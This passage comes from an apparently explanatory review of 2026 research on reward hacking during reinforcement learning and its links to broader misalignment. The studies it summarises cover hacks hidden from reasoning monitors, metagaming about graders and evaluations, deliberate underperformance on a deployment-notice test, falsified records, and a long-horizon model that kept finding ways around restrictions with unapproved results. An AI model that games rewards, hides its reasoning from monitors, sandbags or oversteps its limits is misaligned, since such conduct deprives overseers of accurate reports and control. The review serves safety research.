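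These results come from one company's models and private environments. Golechha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, three loopholes and a version of DAPO. They also trained control models in the same environments with the loopholes closed.

Hacking was easy to reproduce, but the misalignment that accompanied it varied between models and tests. In the version with synthetic documents, two runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had average misalignment scores of 12.8% and 10.0%, and two runs of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 6.3% and 5.7%. Most of the 12.8% came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65% of cases. It gave misaligned answers in at most 5.5% of cases on each of the other tests listed. The increase over the control was clear for the larger Olmo model but less certain for the smaller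 one, because the smaller model's control had also become more misaligned. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from the documents alone.

The documents raised the misalignment scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and the larger GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this effect with its model. Someone comparing the trained models with the original ones would have attributed the change to the reward, although it began before reinforcement learning.

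Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model without the documents, in a wide range of programming environments. Both models discovered hacks by exploration. The tendency to hack carried over to unfamiliar programming tasks and to a chess test that rewards cheating. But the models scored about zero on the misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

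| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model learned of hacks | Hints or documents | Hints or documents | Exploration |
| Range of hacks | A few | Three | Many |
| Misalignment on other tasks | Strong and consistent | Inconsistent | Almost none |
| Effect of forbidding hacks in the prompt | More misalignment | Unclear | None found |

Yudelson and Ivanov showed that the two models can become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on insecure code. Their best guess is that varied training taught the models separate tricks instead of a general disposition. In new environments the models usually tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, for instance, they rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, but they exploited it when they found it. The training may also have been too short, and nearly all of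 it involved software. The documents used in the other studies may also have taught their models to see hacking as a single bad trait.

The evidence on prompt wording also conflicts. Golechha's team compared six prompts on the smaller Olmo model. Inoculation prompts produced the highest misalignment on two of their tests, although the differences were unclear. Yudelson and Ivanov added an emphatic ban on hacking partway through training. Reward fell briefly, then recovered as the models resumed hacking, but misalignment did not increase. The models never mentioned the ban in their reasoning. If they had learned to ignore it, training had no deliberate disobedience to strengthen, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's explanation. However, it shows that forbidding a rewarded behaviour is not enough to produce broad misalignment.

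### Changing what the model writes

Most of these studies identify hacks partly from the model's written reasoning, which training can change without changing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. In the results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

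If the solution features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there are 126 at the end. The number of silent hacks rises from 11 to 46, while the number mentioned in the model's text falls only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while hacking increased.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reward had no access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept writing about hacking at roughly the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write about hacking less. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because a hack that earns reward can become more common even without a penalty on the reasoning.

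OpenAI found little harm when it investigated a similar mistake in 2026. In part of the training for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the models that graded rollouts had also received the written reasoning. OpenAI discovered this by scanning past runs with an automatic detector. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, mostly agreed with its conclusions. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

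One piece of evidence was that graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. OpenAI also ran experiments designed to put pressure on the reasoning. These experiments did not substantially change the properties the researchers measured, and all but one involved more affected samples than any released model.

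Redwood's reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused. The remaining doubt is mostly about rare statements. The comparison of graders could miss an effect on 1% of grades, and training might suppress an occasional remark about seeking power long before it changed anything common enough to measure. The reviewer put the chance of such suppression at about 3%. The scale of commercial training adds to the uncertainty, because even a very small fraction of a run may involve more training than most academic experiments on the subject.

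The Google and OpenAI results are compatible because Google penalised the reasoning directly, whereas OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but it seems to have had little effect on their scores. The strength of the pressure on the reasoning therefore matters more than whether the reasoning was visible. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward function when Claude Mythos was trained, and that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

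Hiding the reasoning from the reward may not protect it completely. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a penalty based only on final answers also made the reasoning less revealing. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write harmless-looking answers can also make its reasoning look harmless. The reasoning also comes before the answer, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, rewarding those answers reinforces that reasoning.

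A KL penalty may have a similar effect. Golechha's team trained pairs of Olmo models that differed only in this penalty. With β at 0.02, the models still hacked, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. One possible reason is that a hack may need only a few unusual tokens of code, while discussing the hack would make a long stretch of reasoning unlikely under the reference model and so incur a larger penalty. The team tried only two such pairs and does not treat the result as established.

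### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI has followed another trait, metagaming, through the training of its reasoning model o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the task describes. In one example, a model facing an impossible programming task considers whether hidden tests will expose its workaround.

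During a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training, the share of answers on alignment tests that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% across checkpoints, although the training included no alignment tasks. This remark never appeared on tests of engineering ability, but metagaming, the broader category, also increased on those tests.

Longer reasoning can't explain the whole increase. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model's incentives mattered more. In another test, remarks about being evaluated became much more common during training when a notice warned the model that a high score would block its deployment, but not when the notice warned that a low score would.

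The model's behaviour changed much less than its reasoning. In a survey that invited the model to deceive a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but did not change significantly overall. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training, and none of the checkpoints developed the malicious character seen in Anthropic's study. More talk about graders is therefore not by itself evidence that a model behaves worse.

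Later training, including safety training, had uneven effects. Between the last checkpoint and the released model, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible programming task. On the test with the deployment notice, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act honestly on that test for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

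Apollo Research and OpenAI saw a related change when they gave o4-mini further capabilities training after anti-scheming training. On the deployment-notice test, deliberate underperformance rose from 0 to 14 of 600 answers, and reasoning about how to satisfy the grader became about 12 percentage points more common. In many of the 14 cases, the model seemed to have concluded that the developers wanted a low score. The researchers left this analysis out of their final paper because they had not checked the findings rigorously enough.

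What a model writes may not be what drives its actions, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed the model's beliefs about the grader and watched what it did. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on synthetic documents. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. The authority could be the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

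$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers them}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader opposes them})$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both rates would rise and the gap would stay near zero. Including the opposing authority addresses the possibility that the model assumes users want whatever graders want.

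The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints of o3, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed closer to zero. Tests of honesty showed the same pattern. Whether the late checkpoint broke a promise to finish a task depended heavily on whether its documents described graders as rewarding success or honesty. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended on this much less.

Højmark's team checked the method on models with known dispositions. A GPT-OSS model trained to hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Three others were trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each showed its largest gap in favour of the authority it was trained to please. But a large gap does not mean that a model will search hard for reward, because the documents state the grader's preference outright. The hacking models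 that Yudelson and Ivanov trained often did not look for it.

A later checkpoint might also learn the documents better, which would widen the gap without any change in disposition. The flat gaps between other authorities don't rule this out, since a model with no preference between two authorities would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. But it does measure how beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, which reading the reasoning cannot do.

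### Persistence in long tasks

Rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks may also teach it not to give up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some sequences of actions led to results that nobody would have approved, even though each step looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited use.

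This is a report of incidents with no comparison run, so it can't show that the reward selected persistence. The model was also more capable than its predecessors, and greater ability alone would have let it get past obstacles that had stopped them. Forgetting also contributed, as the model became worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks and stayed within its limits for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember them.

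### How much comes from reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind found that most of the behaviours that matter for safety in its Gemini models were already present before reinforcement learning. Its interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual collection of example answers. The team then compared the fine-tuned models with the production models, which had also gone through the remaining training stages.

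The results were very similar across the tests, which covered decisions in alignment dilemmas, remarks about being in a test, unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests. The team also measured cheating on a programming task with a timing script, and searched for unwanted behaviour in replies to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The results surprised the team, which now plans to work on safety at the fine-tuning stage. The team warns against extending them to other model families or to later versions of Gemini.

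The comparison is a useful check on the other evidence, because a trait found in a production model may not come from its reward at all. However, it covers only the two endpoints. If reinforcement learning increased a trait and a later stage reduced it, as happened to metagaming on o3's falsification test, the production model would look unchanged. Earlier rewards may also have influenced the example answers. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the output of older ones. If Google's collection contains such text, supervised training could pass on a habit that reinforcement learning strengthened in an earlier model. Testing checkpoints before and after each stage would reveal a trait that rose and then fell, and repeating the fine-tuning without model-written examples would reveal habits passed on from older models.
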